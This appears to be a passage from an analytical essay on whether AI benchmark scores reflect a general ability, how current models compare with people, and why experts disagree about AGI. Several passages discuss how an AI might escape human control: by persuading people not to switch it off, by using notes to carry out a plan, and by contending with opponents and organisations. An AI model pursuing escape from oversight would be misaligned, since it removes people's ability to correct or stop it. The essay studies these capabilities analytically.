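Later work found a factor at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. They kept only this factor after using parallel analysis, which compares the real table of scores with random tables of the same size and discards any factor no larger than chance would produce.

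Krakauer's figure is higher still, at 90%. It comes from 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. But the models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to much stronger ones that reason at length before answering. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone would make the scores rise together.

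To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation between these distances was 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of their variation. A model that scores above the line in mathematics usually does so in programming too. Progress over time therefore explains part of the factor, but far from all of it.

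The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's finding of a single factor with a 2023 analysis that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that such studies need a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, it adds, and AI may need a different one.

### Krakauer's evidence that the factor is weakening

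Krakauer argues that the general factor became stronger while AI companies were building larger versions of much the same design, and weaker once they began to specialise. Some companies concentrated on models that reason at length, others on programming or the use of tools such as web search. Krakauer bases this argument on how much of the variation in scores the first component accounted for in each of four periods, using four of the benchmarks.

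| Period | Number of models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Four models are too few to establish the steep fall suggested by the last figure. Krakauer also shuffled the scores on each benchmark at random, which removes any real relationship between benchmarks, and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled data reached about 64% one time in twenty. With four models, chance should produce a share that high more often. The last period's result is therefore compatible with a weaker factor, an unchanged one or none. Krakauer acknowledges that the shuffling test can't be applied to so few models and calls the result descriptive. The first period has only three models,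 so its 79% is even less informative.

The two middle periods provide better evidence. On all five benchmarks the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Both figures are well above what shuffled data would give, which shows that the factor existed in both periods but not that it weakened between them. The share could also have fallen because the best models were approaching full marks on the easier benchmarks by 2024. When most scores are close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, and correlations fall even if no model has specialised.

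Krakauer also bases the case for specialisation on the correlations that remain after subtracting the general component. Most of them are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, much of this negative correlation is produced by the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its general level on one test has to be below it on another. Five tests with no trade-offs would give an average correlation of about −0.25.

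After the first component is removed, the remaining variation in competition mathematics scores correlates with that in graduate science, and the remaining variation in school arithmetic with that in programming. These pairings may reflect a second component, but parallel analysis did not confirm one in any group of models large enough to test.

### Epoch AI's single capability score

Even if one number summarises the scores well, it is hard to calculate for models from different years, because they have rarely taken the same tests. Old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop reporting them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their formula is

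score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, an old sentence-completion test, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The predicted scores are fairly close on this easy test, but a harder test can separate the two models much more.

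Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is a good fit for a single number per model, but it mainly shows how well the number summarises existing scores, because Ho and colleagues estimated the number from those same scores.

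Ho and colleagues don't think one number is enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues also discuss a principal component analysis of nearly the same data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In that analysis, the first component captured only about half the variation. The second was of borderline significance and combined strength at carrying out tasks on a computer with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

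This profile has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models are still better at software engineering than expected from their general score, but that their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

The difference between Epoch AI's half and Krakauer's 90% is probably due largely to the choice of tests, since similar tests nearly always produce a stronger general factor than varied ones. Krakauer used five written tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Epoch AI's analysis included video, physical reasoning, games and office work, and left out benchmarks from before 2023.

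The choice of tests affects the capability score too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even though the models would be the same.

The score also doesn't establish that one model is *much* more capable than another. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. Ho and colleagues tried to make their units more concrete by relating them to the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. The match was close, but the tasks were mostly in software, so we can learn little about other abilities from the conversion.

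### What could make the scores rise together

The Claudiness analysis describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on apparently unrelated tasks, and improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

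Model size may be a deep cause of the correlation between test scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 types of task, including logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. This factor was related to each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training. After Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size and that treating it as a capability is a mistake.

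That conclusion seems too strong. Even after allowing for size, the correlation is 0.48, about as high as the usual figure for human tests. Kearns's preferred analysis did split the dominant factor into two large ones, but it also converted the scores to a different scale. A version with the converted scores and no information about size produced almost the same split, so the conversion probably caused it. And if larger models are better at most things because of their size, then size is a common cause of their abilities, and the factor would be real, though less mysterious than the word "intelligence" suggests.

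Training data are another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer who gathers more and better text is likely to improve a model in many subjects at once. The text may also contain the test questions. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test was designed to measure, which psychologists call a problem of construct validity. Kearns notes that changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's results sharply. If such contamination affects many benchmarks, it could produce part of the general factor by itself.

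Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, roughly the difference between a quick learner and someone who has studied the whole syllabus. The distinction doesn't matter for ranking models on familiar tests, but it does for Hinton's forecast. In a deep world, an AI that became much better at mathematics and programming would probably also become better at planning or persuasion, even if nobody had trained it to, while in a contingent world it might not.

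### Why the factor does not rank AI against people

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test and 10, 20 and 30 on a puzzle test. The scores on the two tests rise together perfectly, so the general factor accounts for 100% of the variation, and any weighted average with positive weights ranks the models in the same order. A person who scores 30 in mathematics and 70 on the puzzles would be behind every model on the first test but ahead of every model on the second.

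The general factor ranks the three models, but it doesn't determine where the person ranks among them. A plain average gives the best model 55 and the person 50, but converting the scores to standard units first, as in a principal component analysis of the three models, puts the person well ahead. The models differ little on the puzzles, so the person's 40-point lead there is large in standard units.

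A general factor describes differences within the group whose scores were analyzed. Among people, someone who is very fast at arithmetic probably has a good vocabulary too, but the same inference fails for a pocket calculator, which has no vocabulary. A weakness that all the models share doesn't appear in the analysis. If every model scored zero on a test that every child could pass, the scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with scores on other tests. Language models can therefore have a very strong general factor and still have extremely uneven abilities compared with people.

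A related limitation of Epoch AI's formula is that it gives each benchmark one difficulty, which makes sense only if everyone on the scale finds roughly the same things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with small groups of people on three adapted psychological tests of reasoning, memory and flexibility, and found that people and models often struggled with different things. In a memory game about finding tokens hidden in boxes, people scored almost perfectly once they had a record of their earlier moves, but several models with the full record still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found roughly the same versions of the tests difficult as people did. The human groups had about ten members each, so these results are only suggestive.

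The general factor also doesn't measure abilities that the tests leave out. The 38 benchmarks behind Epoch AI's score cover hacking and office work, but none measures persuasion, which is how Hinton expects an AI to stop people from switching it off. A model with a high score may well be persuasive, since so many other abilities go together, but that is an extrapolation from the tested abilities. It would be much safer if the general factor turned out to have a deep cause.

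## How current AI compares with people, ability by ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts for AI the tests that psychologists have been developing for people for more than a century. It defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a "well-educated adult", and grades two OpenAI models against that standard, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Bengio and Marcus are among the paper's 33 co-authors.

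### Ten abilities with equal weights

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped nearly all the major intelligence tests for people since about 2000. It has the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. The ten abilities on their final list each count for 10% of the total.

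| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

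A third of GPT-5's improvement came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero. GPT-5's scores on narrower abilities are also uneven. It got full marks for logical deduction but none for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback or for avoiding made-up facts.

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something today and still know it next week. The tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Both models scored zero because their parameters don't change after training, so they learn nothing lasting from their conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Developers can partly make up for it by giving the model a very long record to read each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this an expensive workaround that fails on tasks requiring weeks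 of experience.

That seems the right way to score memory if the aim is to compare minds. For questions about control, the workaround should probably count, because people would have to control the whole system, including its notes. Those notes could let the system carry out a plan despite poor memory, just as a good notebook can for a person with amnesia.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each had 20% of the weight and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, but about 48% if those three had 5% each. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If the weakest ability alone determined the score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide all the progress between them.

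The total also can't show how far AI exceeds people, because no ability can earn more than 10%, however far above human level it is. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, point out that GPT-5 reads, writes and does mathematics much faster than people. It still gets only 3% for speed, because it is slow at some tasks that involve images, sound or using a computer. The total therefore measures how much of the human range a system covers, and a system could reach 100% by only just matching a well-educated adult at everything on the list.

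Newer models have no official score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used their published scores. Newer models would presumably do better, but any model that scored zero for long-term memory storage could reach 90% at most. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a model would score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. That forecast assumes substantial progress on memory, which Khoja and Hiscott expect will require a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models.

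### Eight abilities inferred from right and wrong answers

A question about a story may test memory, language and understanding of the characters at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability was missing. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the abilities statistically in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*.

Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities that matter in ordinary jobs and about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much of each ability each question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings of them did not agree. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions often demand several abilities together.

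They then estimated each AI system's abilities from its right and wrong answers. For each ability that a question demands, the margin is

m = c − d

where c is the system's level and d is the question's demand. The system's chance of answering correctly depends on all the margins combined:

P(correct) = σ( a − ln( average of e^(−m) ) )

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's formula, and a is a constant that is the same for all systems. The formula gives the smallest margin the most influence because one serious weakness can spoil an answer. With margins of 3 and −1, for example, the ordinary average is 1 but the combined value is about −0.3.

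Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. The table gives the average level for each ability, the share of correct answers on questions that demand it, and its strongest correlation with another ability in the estimates. A high correlation means the method did not separate the two abilities well.

| Ability | Average level | Correct answers | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
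| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% | 0.23 |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% | 0.73 |

All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, with larger differences between abilities than between systems. A general factor cannot show these shared strengths and weaknesses. The resemblance is not complete, since models with similar overall scores had visibly different profiles on *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking.

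The low figure for object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, has some direct support, because the systems answered fewer than half of those questions correctly. The evidence on planning is weaker. The systems did almost as well on questions that require planning as on those that require factual memory, so the large gap between their levels on these two abilities depends on how the formula attributes wrong answers to different abilities. The three weakest abilities are also the three that the method separates least well.

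The table also does not show that AI is worse than people at planning, because Prunty and colleagues did not profile any people and do not treat a demand of 4 on planning as equal to a demand of 4 on language. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for planning, but planning was worth only 1% of their total, and their example task was to plan a two-week trip to three cities with limited flights. A system could pass that test and still be poor at carrying out a long project.

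Averages also understate how well the strongest system did. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on action planning, the next-best system scored 2.37, and the other four averaged about 1.3. Several of the six were small, cheap models that newer ones have since replaced. Planning may therefore no longer be a particular weakness of the best AI, although object permanence and instrumental reasoning were still among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities.

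### Peaks and gaps in late 2026

AI is now strongest in mathematics. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Later that year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that proof alongside one by OpenAI about the equations of fluid flow.

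Yet GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that two slightly older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It reviewed 160 replays and found models that noticed what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked.

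Part of the problem was the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

Newer models do much better with either setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the other it also keeps its reasoning from move to move. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal.

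| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize uses the notes-only setup to compare companies on equal terms. The other setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't forget why they made the last move. But even a perfect score shows only that a model can remember its reasoning during a game, not that it could learn a job over several months, which is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by long-term memory storage.

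Success at such puzzles may also be weaker evidence of general ability than the games' designers hoped. In a competition on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36% on the public leaderboard, though a model that small probably can't do much else.

The best-documented gaps between AI and people involve vision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with its performance on a test of reading analogue clocks, where the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. On a set of spatial puzzles, Khoja and Hiscott report 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for the average person. In 2025 the best models did barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.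 OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, so these figures may not describe the newest systems.

Some apparent failures of reasoning were failures of perception. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture, and with the descriptions they outscored most people. A low score on a reasoning test may therefore mean that a model can reason but interprets images poorly. This matters for predictions because better vision alone could then produce a sudden jump in several abilities.

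### Which people to compare AI with

On 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. That makes it better than an average player, but gives little indication of how it would compare with the best players.

The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. They explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not someone with a college degree. The sample questions cover calculus, the Congress of Vienna, Iran's Guardian Council and judging musical pitch. Many graduates would probably score well below 100%. If a typical graduate scored 80%, GPT-5 would have been 23 points behind that graduate in 2025, rather than the 43 points it fell short of 100%. Nobody can say how large the gap was without scores from a group of adults.

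Experts are an even harder standard. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd judged that AI was still weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company. The recent proofs are strong evidence against his claim about research, at least in mathematics, but almost no evidence about how well AI can lead a company. In mathematics, AI has helped to solve problems that no mathematician had managed to.

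Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out organised groups, and distinguish "human-level" AI from "economy-level" AI, which would compete with everyone's combined skills. But a group is probably the right baseline for an argument about control. A company that runs an AI system has engineers, security staff and managers, and can hire a specialist in whatever the system does well, whereas the adult in Hinton's analogy faces only a roomful of three-year-olds.

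AI systems can form groups too. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked language models for as many distinct ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Teams that pooled ideas from several models did better than any single model, partly because the models were good at different subjects. Human groups can also use AI, as Alpöge did. The most relevant comparison may be between an AI system and people helped by other AI systems, which none of these tests measures.

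### Whether the gaps are closing

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gave four reasons to expect AI's abilities to stay uneven. Toner works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

- Some results are easy to check. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and programming because a computer can tell whether the answer is right. Nobody can score a business strategy until years later.
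- Some jobs depend on information that is hard to put into text. Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward computer systems, with guidance that is partly out of date, and who has to know which people to ask.
- In some settings, other people are trying to make the AI fail. A scientist's assistant has no enemies, but a military system does, and attackers can still trick models with hidden instructions.
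- Physical work is harder to automate than purely mental work, and many apparently mental jobs have a physical part. An event planner needs to walk around the venue.

AI's weak areas can improve quickly. Todd wrote that leading models couldn't match children at Pokémon, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten one of the Pokémon games. On the spatial puzzles that Khoja and Hiscott discuss, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024. Within 15 months, GPT-5 had closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the average person's. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from below 1% to 100% within a year, although some of that rise came from a change in setup.

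Still, this evidence damages Toner's argument less than it seems to, because her reasons would lead us to expect rapid progress in puzzle games and mathematical proofs. A computer can check every move in a puzzle game, the game contains all the information the player needs, nobody is trying to sabotage the player, and nothing physical happens. The same is largely true of mathematical proofs. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC result impressive but expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. To refute Toner, we would need to see similar jumps in work such as managing grants or negotiating with a hostile party.

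Mathur and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for lasting unevenness. They found that stronger models varied more from question to question, with very many ideas on some and few on others, but their scoring method would produce much of this variation by itself. A model's turn ends at its first repetitive or incoherent idea, so luck has a large effect on the count. Suppose a model had a 97% chance of producing another acceptable idea, whatever the question. It would average about 32 ideas, close to the best models in the study, with a standard deviation of about 33. A weaker model with a 90% chance would average 9, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The stronger model's results would look far more uneven even though it was equally good at every question.

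Toner thinks AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, and could be very disruptive before then, but that the order in which abilities arrive deserves more attention. That order also matters for Hinton's argument, because an AI that tried to escape human control would have to contend with opponents, deal with organisations whose workings are only partly written down, and perhaps eventually maintain its own hardware. If Toner is right, these are among the things AI will be slowest to learn, and its results in mathematics are a poor guide to when it will be able to do them.

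## Why experts give different verdicts on the same systems

In October 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in the Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AI had already achieved generality. That month, 2,778 researchers who knew the same few chatbots answered a survey, and their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

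Experts can reach different verdicts on the same systems because they expect different things of AI, or because they mean different things by "general" and "human-level". One way to find out which is to ask each side, without using these terms, what AI can and cannot do. If their answers match, they were disagreeing only about what the terms mean.

### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

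*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

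| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, which were three pairs of a year and a probability, and then averaging the curves. Each date is the year in which the average reached 50%, not the median of the respondents' guesses. This method gives sceptics a lot of influence. If 40% of respondents thought full automation practically impossible this century, the other 60% would have to give it an average probability of 83% before the combined forecast reached 50%.

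In all three surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for machines being better than humans at every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for every task. Taken literally, these answers conflict, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that were better at every task should be better at every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people answered differently when asked about occupations rather than tasks. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart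 and colleagues (2024) added that some people may have counted physical work only when they thought about occupations or, despite the instructions, may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. When respondents had to name the year in which the chance would be 50%, their combined answer for every task was 17 years away. When they had to give the probability for particular years, the combined answer was 34 years away. Many probably had no settled date in mind for "human-level" AI and worked one out from whatever the question suggested. Although the forecasts varied widely, only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about the date.

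Narrower questions produced forecasts that people can check. The respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, three years longer than they expected it to need to outperform people at every task. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, after three years. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last that machines would take over. They seem to have expected AI to do the hardest intellectual work only when it was close to human level, but it did some of that work while it still had trouble with analogue clocks.

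AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Two other recent surveys each asked about a single milestone, so they do not repeat the comparison between tasks and occupations.

In the first, from April and May 2026, the milestone was AI that outperforms a strong professional (one better than 90% of colleagues) on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore see a 40% chance of it happening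 by 2050.

The second survey asked when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030. Epoch AI describes the respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The 20-year gap between the two medians therefore reflects differences in both who answered and what they were asked.

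AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range is better than a single date that depends on how the question is worded. But part of the range's width comes from confusion about the question, which more evidence about AI would not reduce.

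### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in the journal Nature that today's language models already have general intelligence. They used a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they think such a system can make mistakes, lack some skills and work quite differently from a brain, and does not have to be superintelligent. No individual person is perfect or good at everything, so they consider it unfair to demand this of a machine.

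Eddy Chen and colleagues judge AI's intelligence from its behaviour, as people judge one another's, using three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a test from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The second level is gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Eddy Chen and colleagues placed the best models at the second level. The proofs of late 2026 arguably put AI at the third in mathematics, so their case is now stronger.

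Several critics objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the example of a look-up table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replied that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good behaviour and intelligence are different things. That seems right about the concept of intelligence. But a language model is vastly smaller than the table, so it cannot have stored all its answers, and the example doesn't show that whatever it does instead is unintelligent.

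Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we don't need intelligence to explain how language models behave, because it is enough to know that engineers built them to predict the next piece of text. But if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Saying that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it predicts the next line of a correct proof that nobody has written before.

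In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. Philosophers have argued about functionalism for decades, and test scores will not settle the debate. Hinton's argument probably doesn't depend on whether functionalism is true, because a look-up table that always returned the most persuasive reply would be just as hard to switch off as a thinking machine.

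Other critics say that Eddy Chen and colleagues changed the definition. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias to bring up the human ability to move around and handle objects. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds more fault with their question than with their answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are no substitute.

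Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make claims about what AI does, which are more useful because people can test them. When language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. Their other evidence is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a technology can have a small economic effect because firms are slow to adopt it. They also describe AI's mathematical results as rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques, a description that is much harder to defend since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

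A shared definition would not have prevented the dispute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, which is almost the same definition Eddy Chen and colleagues started from. Yet he said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). His colleague Oriol Vinyals said, according to The Decoder, that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

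Eddy Chen and colleagues accept that models learn inefficiently but don't count it against them, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed one. Hendrycks and colleagues do count learning, and give a tenth of their total score to storing new memories. On this point the two groups agree about what the models do and disagree only about whether learning ability should count towards intelligence.

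Eddy Chen and colleagues treat autonomy in a similar way. Current models rarely start anything without a request, but Chen and colleagues say that the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions, would still count as intelligent. This is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it makes their conclusion much less relevant to control, because an oracle, like the advice-only AI that Bengio is working on, takes no actions. Hinton's argument also requires AI to be *much* more intelligent than people, which is more than matching an individual person.

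### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are good only at what they evolved to do, though they think their intelligence is general. He said they are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory, and that they call the world champion brilliant only because they compare him with other people.

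Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He compared brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He said such a system can in principle learn anything computable. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

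Hassabis and LeCun were mostly answering different questions. Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited time, memory and data, while LeCun was talking about what people can do with the brains they have. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. Neither meaning of "general" helps to rank minds, because an ordinary laptop is about as general as a person in Hassabis's sense and nothing is general in LeCun's.

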